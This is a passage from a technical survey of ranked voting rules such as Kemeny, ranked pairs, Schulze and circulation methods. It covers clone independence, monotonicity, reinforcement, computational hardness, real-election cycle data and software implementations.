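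Immunity to spoilers requires that if a would win without b, and a majority prefers a to b, then a and b don't both lose when b joins. According to Holliday and Pacuit, Split Cycle is the only clone-independent rule they know of that satisfies this and for which adding voters can always reduce a tie to one winner. Kemeny's rule and the margin circulation rule violate immunity to spoilers in the split election, where A₁ would win without A₂ and beats A₂, but C wins when both run.

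### Which clone should win

Composition consistency, which Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced in 1996, is stronger than independence of clones because it also restricts which member of a group of clones can win. A rule is composition consistent if applying it once to all the candidates gives the same result as applying it in two steps, first with each group of clones treated as a single candidate and then among the members of each winning group.

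In the split election, the group containing A₁ and A₂ wins, and A₁ beats A₂ by 8 to 7, so A₁ should win alone. Schulze's rule and Split Cycle elect both because A₁'s margin over A₂ is only 1, while a chain of strength 3 leads from each clone to the other through B and C. The heaviest-tree rule also ties them. River elects A₂ if the tie-breaking ballot is one of the seven that prefer A₂.

Instant runoff can do worse. In the earlier election with twelve voters, it elects A₁ although nine of the twelve prefer A₂, because A₂ has only two first places and drops out in the first round. Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs is composition-consistent when one voter serves as the tie-breaker. It loses this property if it instead elects everybody who wins with some voter as the tie-breaker.

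If every party is a clone group, a composition-consistent rule gives the same result whether the ballot lists all the candidates or only the parties, with the winning party then choosing among its own candidates by the same rule. Candidates could therefore wait until their party had won before deciding whether to run. Under a rule that is only independent of clones, running still can't hurt a candidate's party, but this is harder to see, so a candidate who doubts it may withdraw unnecessarily.

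Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any rule that treats candidates equally into a composition-consistent one. The method finds the groups of clones, which can be nested, applies the rule to the groups, and then applies it within the winning group. The conversion preserves the Condorcet and Smith criteria. The converted version of Kemeny's rule elects A₁ in the split election.

Changing a single ballot can undo this repair. Suppose one of the six voters who rank A₁ > A₂ > B > C moves B up between the clones. The election then has no clones, so the converted rule is the same as Kemeny's rule, and C wins again.

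No rule that outputs rankings and treats voters equally can be composition-consistent. Two opposite ballots, a > b > c and c > b > a, show why. Every pair is tied, so equal treatment requires the rule to allow both orders of any two candidates. If we group a with b, composition consistency requires the rule to output exactly the rankings in which c is first or last. If we group b with c, it requires exactly those in which a is first or last. These sets differ, so no rule can meet both requirements.

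### Candidates who are almost clones

Exact clones are rare when many people vote. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. One might hope that a clone-proof rule stays unaffected when this share is small.

Every rule that follows the majority when only two candidates run violates the strongest version of this property. Suppose 50 voters rank a > b > c, 50 rank c > b > a and one ranks a > c > b. Only the last voter ranks c between a and b. A Condorcet rule elects a, who beats each rival by 51 to 50. If a withdraws, c beats b by 51 to 50, so b doesn't win in a's place. Delemazure completes the argument by showing that a similar problem arises if a rule elects b or c when all three run.

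A weaker version requires only that we can remove one of the two near-clones without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all violate even this, however small the share of voters who separate the pair. In one of Delemazure's examples, scaled to 1,000 voters, 13 voters separate a and b. The majorities are a over b by 980, b over c by 12, c over a by 8, a over d by 4 and d over b by 2, while c and d tie. Ranked pairs skips c over a because it would complete a cycle, and elects a. But the pair loses if we remove either a or b. Without b, c's majority over a no longer completes a cycle, so c wins. Without a, d wins.

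Such examples need a complicated cycle. Delemazure proves that the weaker property holds for any rule that elects from the Smith set and ignores candidates outside it, provided the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three candidates. The proof assumes a single winner. The theorem covers Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, and the margin circulation rule meets the same conditions. The split election in which Kemeny's rule failed had four candidates in its Smith set.

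Delemazure also looked for exact clones and near-clones in real rankings. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections had a pair of exact clones, even though parties there often nominate several candidates and he kept only the ballots that ranked everyone. In the average election, 24% of voters ranked another candidate between the closest pair, or 45% if the two had to come from different parties. Exact clones appeared in 22 of 48 figure-skating competitions with seven to nine judges, and in 943 of 2,581 votes in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model.

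The next table covers pairs of candidates separated by at least one voter but at most 20% of voters. It gives the share of these pairs for which the result stayed the same whichever candidate was removed, and in brackets the share for which it stayed the same after at least one of the two removals.

| Rule | Scottish elections | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 94% (100%) | 83% (96%) |
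| Instant runoff | 94% (100%) | 85% (96%) |
| Borda | 84% (92%) | 71% (93%) |
| Most first places | 84% (87%) | 73% (92%) |

The clone-proof rules do better on near-clones in both collections, so the exact property is some guide to practice, although its guarantee doesn't extend to near-clones. The bracketed figures are less informative. In the groups of five, Delemazure found that instant runoff violated the weaker property less often for pairs that no voter ranked together than for moderately close pairs, because one candidate in such a distant pair is usually a clear loser whose removal changes nothing.

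The study didn't test Kemeny's rule or the circulation rules. These rules should differ from ranked pairs mainly in elections without a Condorcet winner, so they would probably have few chances to fail in the Scottish elections.

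## When support grows, electorates merge or ballots are reversed

Adding clones changes the list of candidates but not voters' opinions. A rule should also respond sensibly when the ballots change because a winner gains support, two electorates merge, or every voter reverses their ranking.

### More support for a winner

Instant runoff stopped electing A when two of seventeen voters moved A from second place to first. Kemeny's rule elects A on both sets of ballots. Before the change, A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. Afterwards A beats B by 9 and the other margins are the same, so C's majority over A is still the smallest and Kemeny's rule still overrides it.

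Aazami and Bray prove that every rule in their exponent family is monotonic when the best order is unique. If voters move the winner A up, each of A's contests shifts in A's favour or stays the same. A shift in A's contest with B helps only the orders that place A above B. The winning order places A above everybody, so it benefits from every shift and no other order can overtake it. For the same reason, if A tops one of several tied best orders, that order is still among the best. Ranked pairs is monotonic too. When the margins are nonzero and distinct before and after the change, this follows because a large enough exponent reproduces ranked pairs in both elections.

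For the flow network method, Bubboloni and Gori prove that if *x* is at least level with *y*, gaining votes can't put *x* below *y*. Suppose *x* gains *a* votes over *y* and *y* loses *b* votes over *x*. The maximum flow from *x* to *y* rises by at least *a*, because the old flow still fits and the direct arc can carry *a* more units. The maximum flow from *y* to *x* falls by at least *b*, because the group of candidates that limited it now has at least *b* fewer votes leading out of it. The difference between the two flows therefore moves towards *x* by at least *a* + *b*. In their competition between four teams, A and C were joint winners, but A would have won alone if it had won one of the two matches it lost to D.

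Gori proves that the heaviest-tree rule is monotonic, and exchanging branches shows why. Let T be the heaviest tree before the change, with root A, and let U be any tree with a different root. If we exchange the arcs that lead to the candidates below A in U with the arcs that lead to them in T, the results, T′ and U′, are still trees with the same roots as T and U. The exchange preserves their combined weight, and U′ weighed no more than T before the change, so T′ weighed at least as much as U. T′ contains every arc of U that leaves A, and no arc into A. Extra support for A therefore helps T′ at least as much as it helps U.

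### A derivation for the circulation rules

The circulation rules are also monotonic. The following argument derives this from the levels and charges of the dual problem, but it is not a published theorem.

1. Let A be a winner, so that no vote against A remains. By the strong complementary slackness conditions of Atkinson and colleagues, there is a best set of levels in which every vote against A has a positive charge. If we fix A's level at 0, every rival with votes over A is below level 1.
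2. Now some voters move A above a rival j. A vote for A over j costs $\max(0, 1 + y_j)$ and a vote for j over A costs $\max(0, 1 - y_j)$. Each voter who switches therefore changes the total by

$$\max(0, 1 + y_j) - \max(0, 1 - y_j),$$

which never falls as j's level rises.

3. Take the old best levels and any best levels for the new election, both with A at 0, and give each candidate the lower of its two levels. The result is also best for the new election, for the reason explained below.
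4. No rival is now higher than before. Every rival with votes over A is still below level 1, so every vote against A still has a positive charge. Every maximum circulation must cancel such votes, and A still wins.

Step 3 depends on the charge being convex. Suppose we form a lower set from the smaller of each candidate's two levels and a higher set from the larger. For any vote, the two gaps between the candidates concerned either stay the same or move closer together with the same sum, so the combined charge can't rise. Under the old ballots, the higher set's charge is at least that of the old best levels, so the lower set's charge is at most that of the new election's best levels. The change in step 2 also adds no more to the lower set's charge than to that of the new best levels.

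The argument also works on margins, because moving A up shifts a margin in A's favour, and the resulting change in the charge again never falls as the rival's level rises. So A still wins, though possibly in a tie. For example, in Aazami and Bray's four-candidate election, a few extra votes for A over B leave the two tied.

### Merging two electorates

An order's Kemeny penalty is its number of disagreements with the voters, so its penalty in a merged electorate is the sum of its penalties in the two parts. If an order is best for both parts, it is therefore best for the whole, and any order that is worse for either part is worse for the whole.

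This is reinforcement applied to rankings. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies reinforcement, treats all voters and candidates equally, and meets their Condorcet condition. That condition forbids placing a candidate directly below one it beats head to head. It also requires that if two neighbours in a chosen ranking tie head to head, the rule also chooses the ranking with those two swapped.

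Ranked pairs lacks reinforcement even for whole rankings. The margins in these two districts are all even, so by Debord's theorem some ballots produce them:

| Majority | First district | Second district | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| A over C | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| B over D | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| C over D | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| D over A | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B over C | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In each district, ranked pairs skips D's majority of 6 over A because a chain of larger majorities leads from A to D. The chain goes through B in the first district and through C in the second, and the result in both is A > B > C > D. After the merger, each chain includes a majority of only 10, while D's majority over A has grown to 12. Ranked pairs therefore locks D's majority, and D moves from last place to first. Schulze's rule, River and the heaviest-tree rule also elect A in each district and D in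 the merged electorate. Kemeny's rule gives A > B > C > D in both districts and after the merger, since overriding D's majority of 12 gives a smaller total than overriding two of 10.

Kemeny's guarantee doesn't extend to winners. Young proved that no Condorcet rule that chooses only winners can satisfy reinforcement, and Kemeny's rule fails it in a ten-ballot example. Three voters rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and three rank C > A > B, so all three candidates tie. A tenth voter ranks A > C > B, and A is the only winner on that ballot. Reinforcement requires A to be the only winner of the merged election too. The merged margins are 4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 2 for C over A. Kemeny's rule has two best orders, A > B > C and C > A > B. The margin circulation rule cancels 2 from each arc and leaves only A above B. Both rules elect A and C jointly.

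The tenth ballot weakened B's majority over C by as much as it weakened C's majority over A, though the result looks unfair to A because the tenth voter prefers A to C. Reinforcement for rankings does not apply here because the two groups share no best ranking. The first nine voters leave A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B tied, and the tenth chooses A > C > B.

Among rules that choose only winners, few satisfy reinforcement except those that award points for places on the ballot, as Borda's rule does. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) shows that, of these, only the rule that elects the candidate with the most first places also satisfies a limited form of clone invariance.

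### What the raw-vote rule keeps

The raw-vote circulation rule has a version of Kemeny's guarantee. Its charges are sums over votes, so a merged electorate's total charge is the sum of its parts' charges. If some set of levels is best for both parts, the best sets for the whole are exactly those that are best for both. The merged order then keeps every comparison that either part had settled.

This guarantee applies to levels, so it doesn't ensure reinforcement for winners. The raw-vote rule also elects A and C on the ten ballots. The best levels for the first nine ballots put any two candidates at most one level apart, while the best levels for the tenth put A and B at least two apart, so no levels are best for both.

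Even where it applies, the guarantee conflicts with the Condorcet criterion. In an earlier election, two voters ranked the candidates A > B > C and C > A > B, and A and C won jointly. Suppose three more voters join, whose rankings A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C tie all the candidates. A now beats both B and C by 3 to 2. The raw-vote rule still elects A and C, as if the new voters had not joined, while the margin circulation rule elects A alone. Charges on margins don't add across the two groups, because opposite margins cancel when the groups merge.

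Bubboloni and Gori prove a weaker guarantee for the flow network method. If it ties all the candidates in each of two elections, it also ties them all in the merged election, because each candidate still has as many wins as losses. With complete ballots, the method agrees with Borda's rule, so it has full reinforcement.

### New voters who rank the winner first

Monotonicity guarantees that a winner still wins when existing voters move it up, but not when new supporters join the election. In the earlier five-candidate election, Kemeny's rule and the margin circulation rule both elect A, although D beats A by 6. D loses only to C and E, by 4 each, and ties with B. Suppose five more voters all rank A first and D second. D now beats A, C and E by 1 each and B by 5, so every Condorcet rule must elect D, and under these two rules the five voters have made their favourite lose by voting.

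A rule satisfies positive involvement if adding a voter who ranks a winner first never makes that winner lose. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no rule can combine this property with three others: electing the Condorcet winner, never electing a Condorcet loser (a candidate who loses to every other candidate head-to-head), and resolvability, which means that one additional voter can always turn any tied winner into the sole winner. The proof uses five candidates. The conflict remains if we allow any fixed number of additional voters to break the tie, or if independence of clones replaces the Condorcet loser condition. An earlier theorem by Holliday (2024) applied only to rules that depend on the order of the margins by size, such as ranked pairs, while the new one also covers rules that add margins up.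 Of the four original properties, ranked pairs lacks only positive involvement, Split Cycle lacks only resolvability, and minimax lacks only the guarantee against electing a Condorcet loser.

### Reversing every ballot

If every voter reverses their ranking, each margin keeps its size but changes direction. The reverse of any order then overrides majorities in the same contests as the original order did before. Aazami and Bray conclude that every rule in the exponent family reverses its order. Ranked pairs also reverses its order when the margins are distinct, because it considers the contests in the same sequence and meets the same cycles in the opposite direction.

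The strong partial order also reverses, on both raw votes and margins. Reversing every arc turns each circulation into one with the same total, so the maximum circulations correspond and leave votes on the same arcs, now pointing the other way. A sole winner is above everyone else, so it comes last after the reversal, but a joint winner can win both times. In the two-voter election, C is unrelated to A and B, so it shares first place before and after the reversal.

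Schulze reports that Donald Saari rejected minimax in 1994 because it lacks reversal symmetry. In the earlier election where D loses to A, B and C by 1 each, minimax elects D. If every voter reverses their ballot, D beats everyone by 1 and minimax elects D again, so under minimax D is both the best candidate and the worst. Schulze's rule avoids this, and Bubboloni and Gori prove that the flow network method also reverses its results when the ballots are reversed.

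### Removing the candidate in last place

If a rule reverses its order when every ballot is reversed, its last-place candidate is the one who would win on the reversed ballots. Aazami and Bray prove that under any rule in the exponent family, the withdrawal of the last-place candidate doesn't change the order of the others. That candidate's contests add the same penalty to every order that places the candidate last, so they don't affect the best arrangement of the others. The same holds for the candidate in first place, so if the winner declines the job, the runner-up wins a recount of the same ballots. The withdrawal of a candidate in the middle can change the order of the others. In the five-candidate election, Kemeny's rule ranks E between A and D, and the winner changes from A to D if E withdraws.

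Schulze's rule and the circulation rules give no such guarantee even for last place. In Aazami and Bray's four-candidate election, all the rules in this table rank D last:

| Rule | Winner with D | Winner without D |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny and ranked pairs | A | A |
| Margin circulation | A and B | A |
| Schulze and total flow on margins | B | A |

Without D, A beats both of the others and wins under every Condorcet rule. D's majority of 7 over A gives B a chain to A and creates the longer cycle that cancels A's majority over B. The raw-vote rule fails in the same way in the 101-ballot election, where B wins alone with D in last place but shares the win with A if D withdraws. These failures would matter most when officials disqualify a candidate after the count, because removing someone the rule had ranked last could then change who wins the office.

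## Computing the result and handling ties

All of these rules start from the same table of votes for each pair of candidates, and with three or four candidates a person can compute the result by hand. With fifty candidates, a computer can still run ranked pairs and the flow rules in almost no time, while Kemeny's rule may need a long search. Tied margins are a separate problem and affect ranked pairs most.

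### Why Kemeny's rule is hard

Four candidates have 24 possible orders, ten have about 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A quicker method than checking every order starts with small groups of candidates and builds up. The best order of a group puts some candidate x first, which overrides any majorities the others hold over x, and then lists the others in their own best order. Each group therefore needs only one calculation. Twenty candidates form about a million groups, which a computer can handle easily, but each further candidate doubles the number.

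John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's problem is NP-hard. By 2019, researchers had proved it NP-hard for every fixed number of voters above two, except three and five. With two voters the problem is easy, because each ballot is a best order. Peters (2026) proved both remaining cases NP-hard in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof for five voters in under seven hours and one for three voters in about four. Peters simplified the three-voter proof with the help of AI models and had a computer check it in the proof language Lean.

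The proof turns a known hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, into an election. Peters represents each point by six blocks of candidates, A to F. Each block beats all the later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Every order of the blocks overrides at least three of these majorities. Two of the orders that override exactly three, A > B > C > D > E > F and D > A > E > B > F > C, represent the two groups the point could join. Each link adds two more candidates. One has a lower penalty if at least one end of the link is in the first group, and the other if at least one end is in the second. Both get the lower penalty only when the link runs between the groups, so the best order gives a division with the most links between them.

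For a network of n points, each block contains 1,000(n + 1)⁴ candidates, so ten points produce an election with more than 878 million candidates. The theorem shows that no method is fast for every election, unless all NP problems have fast methods, but it does not prevent finding the Kemeny order of ten candidates.

*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, which contains an independent proof for three voters, also shows where the problem becomes hard. If more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majorities have no cycle and directly give the best order. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the voters disagree with each majority, so at least one voter must agree with all three, which no ranking allows. Any longer cycle would imply a three-way cycle among some of its members.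 Once the guaranteed agreement falls to two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard.

The same paper also proves that checking a finished order is hard. Anyone can refute a false claim that an order is best by producing a better one, but no known type of short proof works for every true claim. This is a drawback for an official who has to defend a result. The chains in Zavist and Tideman's test provide such a proof for ranked pairs, as does a matching set of levels for a maximum circulation.

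For complete ballots, fast methods can get close to the fewest possible disagreements with the voters. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) cites a guarantee that ranking candidates by the number of votes against them, which gives the Borda order, never produces more than five times as many disagreements as Kemeny's order. Copeland's ranking usually comes closer in experiments. But a nearly optimal order can still have the wrong winner. In the fifteen-ballot election, C > A > B has 20 disagreements, compared with 18 for the best order, yet it elects C instead of A.

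### How solvers find the exact order

Exact solvers first split the candidates into blocks that can be ordered separately. The Smith set comes first in every best order, so it can be the first block, the Smith set of the remaining candidates can be the second, and so on.

Inside a block, some pairs have only one possible order. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) improves an earlier test for such pairs. Aazami and Bray's four-candidate election illustrates the idea, with majorities of A over C by 11, C over D by 9, D over A by 7, B over C by 5, B over D by 3 and A over B by 1.

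1. Suppose an order places C above A. Moving A up to just above C gains 11 and loses at most the 7 from passing D. Every best order therefore has A above C.
2. Suppose an order places D above C. Moving D down to just below C gains 9 and again loses at most 7, from passing A. So C is above D, and therefore A is above D, although D beat A.
3. Suppose an order places C above B. A is already above C, so only D can lie between them. Moving B up to just above C gains 5, plus 3 if it passes D. So B is above C.
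4. Suppose an order places B above A. C and D are both below A, so nobody lies between B and A, and swapping the two gains 1. So A is above B.

The method gives A > B > C > D without comparing any complete orders. Phung and Hamel's version considers both possible moves for a pair at once and gives each a weight, which can prove that one of them is an improvement even when neither passes the test alone.

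An integer program handles the pairs that remain. It has one variable for each pair of candidates x and y, which is 1 if x is ranked above y and 0 if y is ranked above x. For every three candidates, two constraints rule out the two possible cycles. A hundred candidates need 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the best total. It then divides the problem into cases and discards any case whose bound is no lower than the total of the best order found so far. Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam compared bounds of this kind with those from packing cycles. The packing bound is exact in the four-candidate election, so a solver could stop as soon as it found A > B > C > D.

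How difficult this is depends heavily on how much the voters agree. Alnur Ali and Marina Meilă compared 104 methods in 2012 and distinguished elections with strong consensus, weak consensus and none. Phung and Hamel measured the effect by generating ballots from the statistical model described earlier, in which a larger φ means noisier ballots. With 500 candidates and ten voters, they obtained these averages:

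| φ | Chance that a voter orders two neighbours correctly | Pairs settled before the search | Largest block from majorities alone | Largest block after settling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 57% | 99.8% | 27 | 11 |
| 0.85 | 54% | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 53% | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 51% | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

This preparation took about seven seconds on average in the slowest of these settings. Phung and Hamel also ran the full search on 2,400 simulated elections with 100 candidates, using a laptop and the commercial solver Gurobi. All but four finished within the 300-second limit, and those four had only five voters, who ranked the candidates almost at random. On real rankings from the PrefLib database, four elections exceeded the limit, each with a block of more than 200 candidates. Computing time is therefore a weak objection to Kemeny's rule for public elections. It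 is a more serious objection for ranking hundreds of films or search results, where a method might also have to run many times a day.

### Ranked pairs when margins tie

Ranked pairs needs only a sorted list of majorities and a check for each one, so a hundred candidates require at most 4,950 checks.

Equal margins are often unavoidable in small electorates. With nine candidates and 33 voters who submit complete ballots, there are 36 contests but only 17 possible margins, the odd numbers from 1 to 33, so some contests must have equal margins. These ties matter only when the processing order changes which majority closes a cycle, as in the earlier election where ties let a clone of A create a new winner.

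There are three common ways to deal with this:

- A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties. This gives one winner, but favours some candidates over others.
- A chosen voter's ballot breaks ties, as in Zavist and Tideman's clone-proof version. This treats the candidates equally, but not the voters.
- Every candidate who wins under some way of breaking ties is elected jointly. Delemazure uses this approach, known as parallel-universe tie-breaking.

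Only the last treats all voters and all candidates equally. Döring and colleagues point out that no rule can do that and always elect a single candidate.

Equal treatment makes the calculation much harder. Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given candidate wins under at least one way of breaking ties. Zavist and Tideman's test quickly checks any proposed order, but there may be too many orders to try them all. Ten equal majorities can be processed in about 3.6 million different sequences.

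The Python package pref_voting offers all three methods. Its documentation page *Margin Methods* warns that the equal-treatment version of ranked pairs can take a very long time, and describes a variant that returns no result if the calculation would take too long. In one example from that page, relabelled here, the four ballots are B > C > A > D, D > C > A > B, A > C > B > D and B > A > C > D. A, B and C each beat D by 3 to 1 and tie with one another. Under ranked pairs, the package elects A when one fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, C when the reverse order does, and B when the first voter does. Anyone who uses ranked pairs in a small group should therefore choose the tie-break before seeing the ballots.

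### Flows, chains and trees

Finding a maximum circulation takes on the order of nm log² n steps, for n candidates and m arcs. Atkinson and colleagues take this bound from a 1987 algorithm by Andrew Goldberg and Robert Tarjan. All the strong arcs can be found by solving a single minimum-cost flow problem, which has the same bound. The vote graph has at most n(n − 1) arcs, so the bound grows roughly as the cube of the number of candidates. The number of voters affects only the time needed to count the pairs.

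Li Chen and co-authors published a faster method in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2025. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of arcs, so in theory computing the circulation rules takes little more time than reading the table of pairs. The speedup makes no practical difference in an election with ten candidates, which has at most 90 arcs.

The other rules based on flows and chains are also efficient:

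- The flow network method solves one maximum-flow problem for each ordered pair of candidates. With complete ballots and raw votes it can simply add up Borda counts.
- Schulze's rule takes each candidate z in turn and checks whether a chain through z is stronger than the best chain found so far between each x and y. This takes about n³ steps.
- The heaviest-tree rule can use a method from the 1960s that picks the heaviest arc into each candidate except the root. If these arcs form a cycle, the method merges its members into one point, adjusts the weights and repeats.
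- River sorts the majorities as ranked pairs does and needs the same kind of tie-break.

### One ranking, several winners or contradictory rankings

When all the margins are different, ranked pairs gives a single result, but Kemeny's rule can still tie. Suppose that A beats C by 14, A beats B by 12, D beats A by 10, C beats D by 6, B beats D by 4 and B beats C by 2. Every cycle includes D's majority over A. The smallest total margin an order can override is 10, either by overriding that majority or by overriding both majorities against D (6 + 4). Kemeny's rule therefore has two best orders, A > B > C > D and D > A > B > C.

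A solver that stops at the first optimal order would report one of these without indicating that the other exists. According to *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, checking that a given optimal order is the only one is also hard.

Ranked pairs gives only D > A > B > C, because it locks D's majority of 10 over A before it reaches the two majorities against D. The margin circulation rule cancels D's margin over A and both margins against D by sending 4 units around A→B→D→A, 4 around A→C→D→A and 2 around A→B→C→D→A. This leaves margins of 6 on A→B and 10 on A→C, so A ranks above B and C, D is not ranked relative to any other candidate, and A and D win jointly.

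This seems the most accurate summary of the two Kemeny orders, which disagree only about D. It is less useful when exactly one candidate must take office, because an organization then needs a second rule to choose between A and D.

### How often real elections contain a cycle

All the Condorcet rules elect the same candidate when there is a Condorcet winner, so the number of elections without one limits how often they can disagree about who wins. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined three collections of elections:

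| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |

Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs could therefore have chosen different winners in at most 16 of these 1,936 elections, or 0.8%. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar figure, 13 of 1,171 ranked-choice elections. These counts exclude cycles among losing candidates, which can change a full ranking but not the winner.

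The share is higher outside politics. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also covers sports results and rankings of cities, 86% of the elections have a Condorcet winner. In another 8%, some candidate is unbeaten but ties with at least one rival. In the remaining 6%, every candidate loses to somebody, so there must be a majority cycle. For the city rankings, the three shares are 37%, 28% and 35%.

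Todd and Volić also compared minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule on the elections without a Condorcet winner, and found that they agreed except where ties complicated the comparison. They didn't test Kemeny's rule or the circulation method, but two of the elections are easy to work out by hand. In one, a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs on margins both override Manigo's win over Hutchinson and elect him. The margin circulation rule subtracts 46 from each margin and also elects Hutchinson.

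In the 2021 council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat the other two candidates. On margins, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the circulation rule all override or cancel Worlobah's 15-vote win and elect Arab. But Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. This can't be the result on margins, because her only defeat is larger than Arab's. They probably measured majorities by winning votes, which would change the winner here even though switching among these rules does not.

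As shown earlier, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the margin circulation rule can disagree only when the Smith set has at least four candidates or when margins tie. Actual disagreements are therefore even rarer in politics, but the bound for online polls is much weaker because more than a quarter of them lack a Condorcet winner.

Atkinson and colleagues left for future work a test of how well their method recovers a true order from noisy votes, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The small elections worked by hand show how the method can differ from the others, but not which is more accurate on average. A useful experiment would generate ballots from a known order and compare the winners, but it would also need a way to score joint winners and unranked pairs, since a method can avoid mistakes by leaving everything unranked.

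### Software

The pref_voting package implements minimax, Schulze's rule (under the name Beat Path), Split Cycle, ranked pairs and River. For Kemeny's rule, a short program that works through groups of candidates can handle up to about twenty candidates, and an integer-programming solver such as Gurobi can handle larger elections.

The circulation rules need only a general minimum-cost flow solver, such as those in the free packages NetworkX and OR-Tools. These solvers work best with whole numbers, so the flow problem with a small penalty has to be multiplied by m + 1:

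1. Replace each arc of capacity q by two parallel arcs. Give the first a capacity of (m + 1)q − 1 and a cost of −(m + 1) per unit, and the second a capacity of 1 and a cost of −m.
2. Require every candidate to receive as much as it sends, and minimize the total cost.
3. Keep the original arcs whose second copy carries nothing, and put i above j whenever a path of these arcs leads from i to j.

For the margins of the fifteen ballots, m is 3, and the two copies of each edge have capacities 27 and 1 for A→B, 19 and 1 for B→C, and 11 and 1 for C→A. The solver sends 12 units around the cycle. Only C→A needs its second copy, so A→B and B→C remain and the order is A > B > C.
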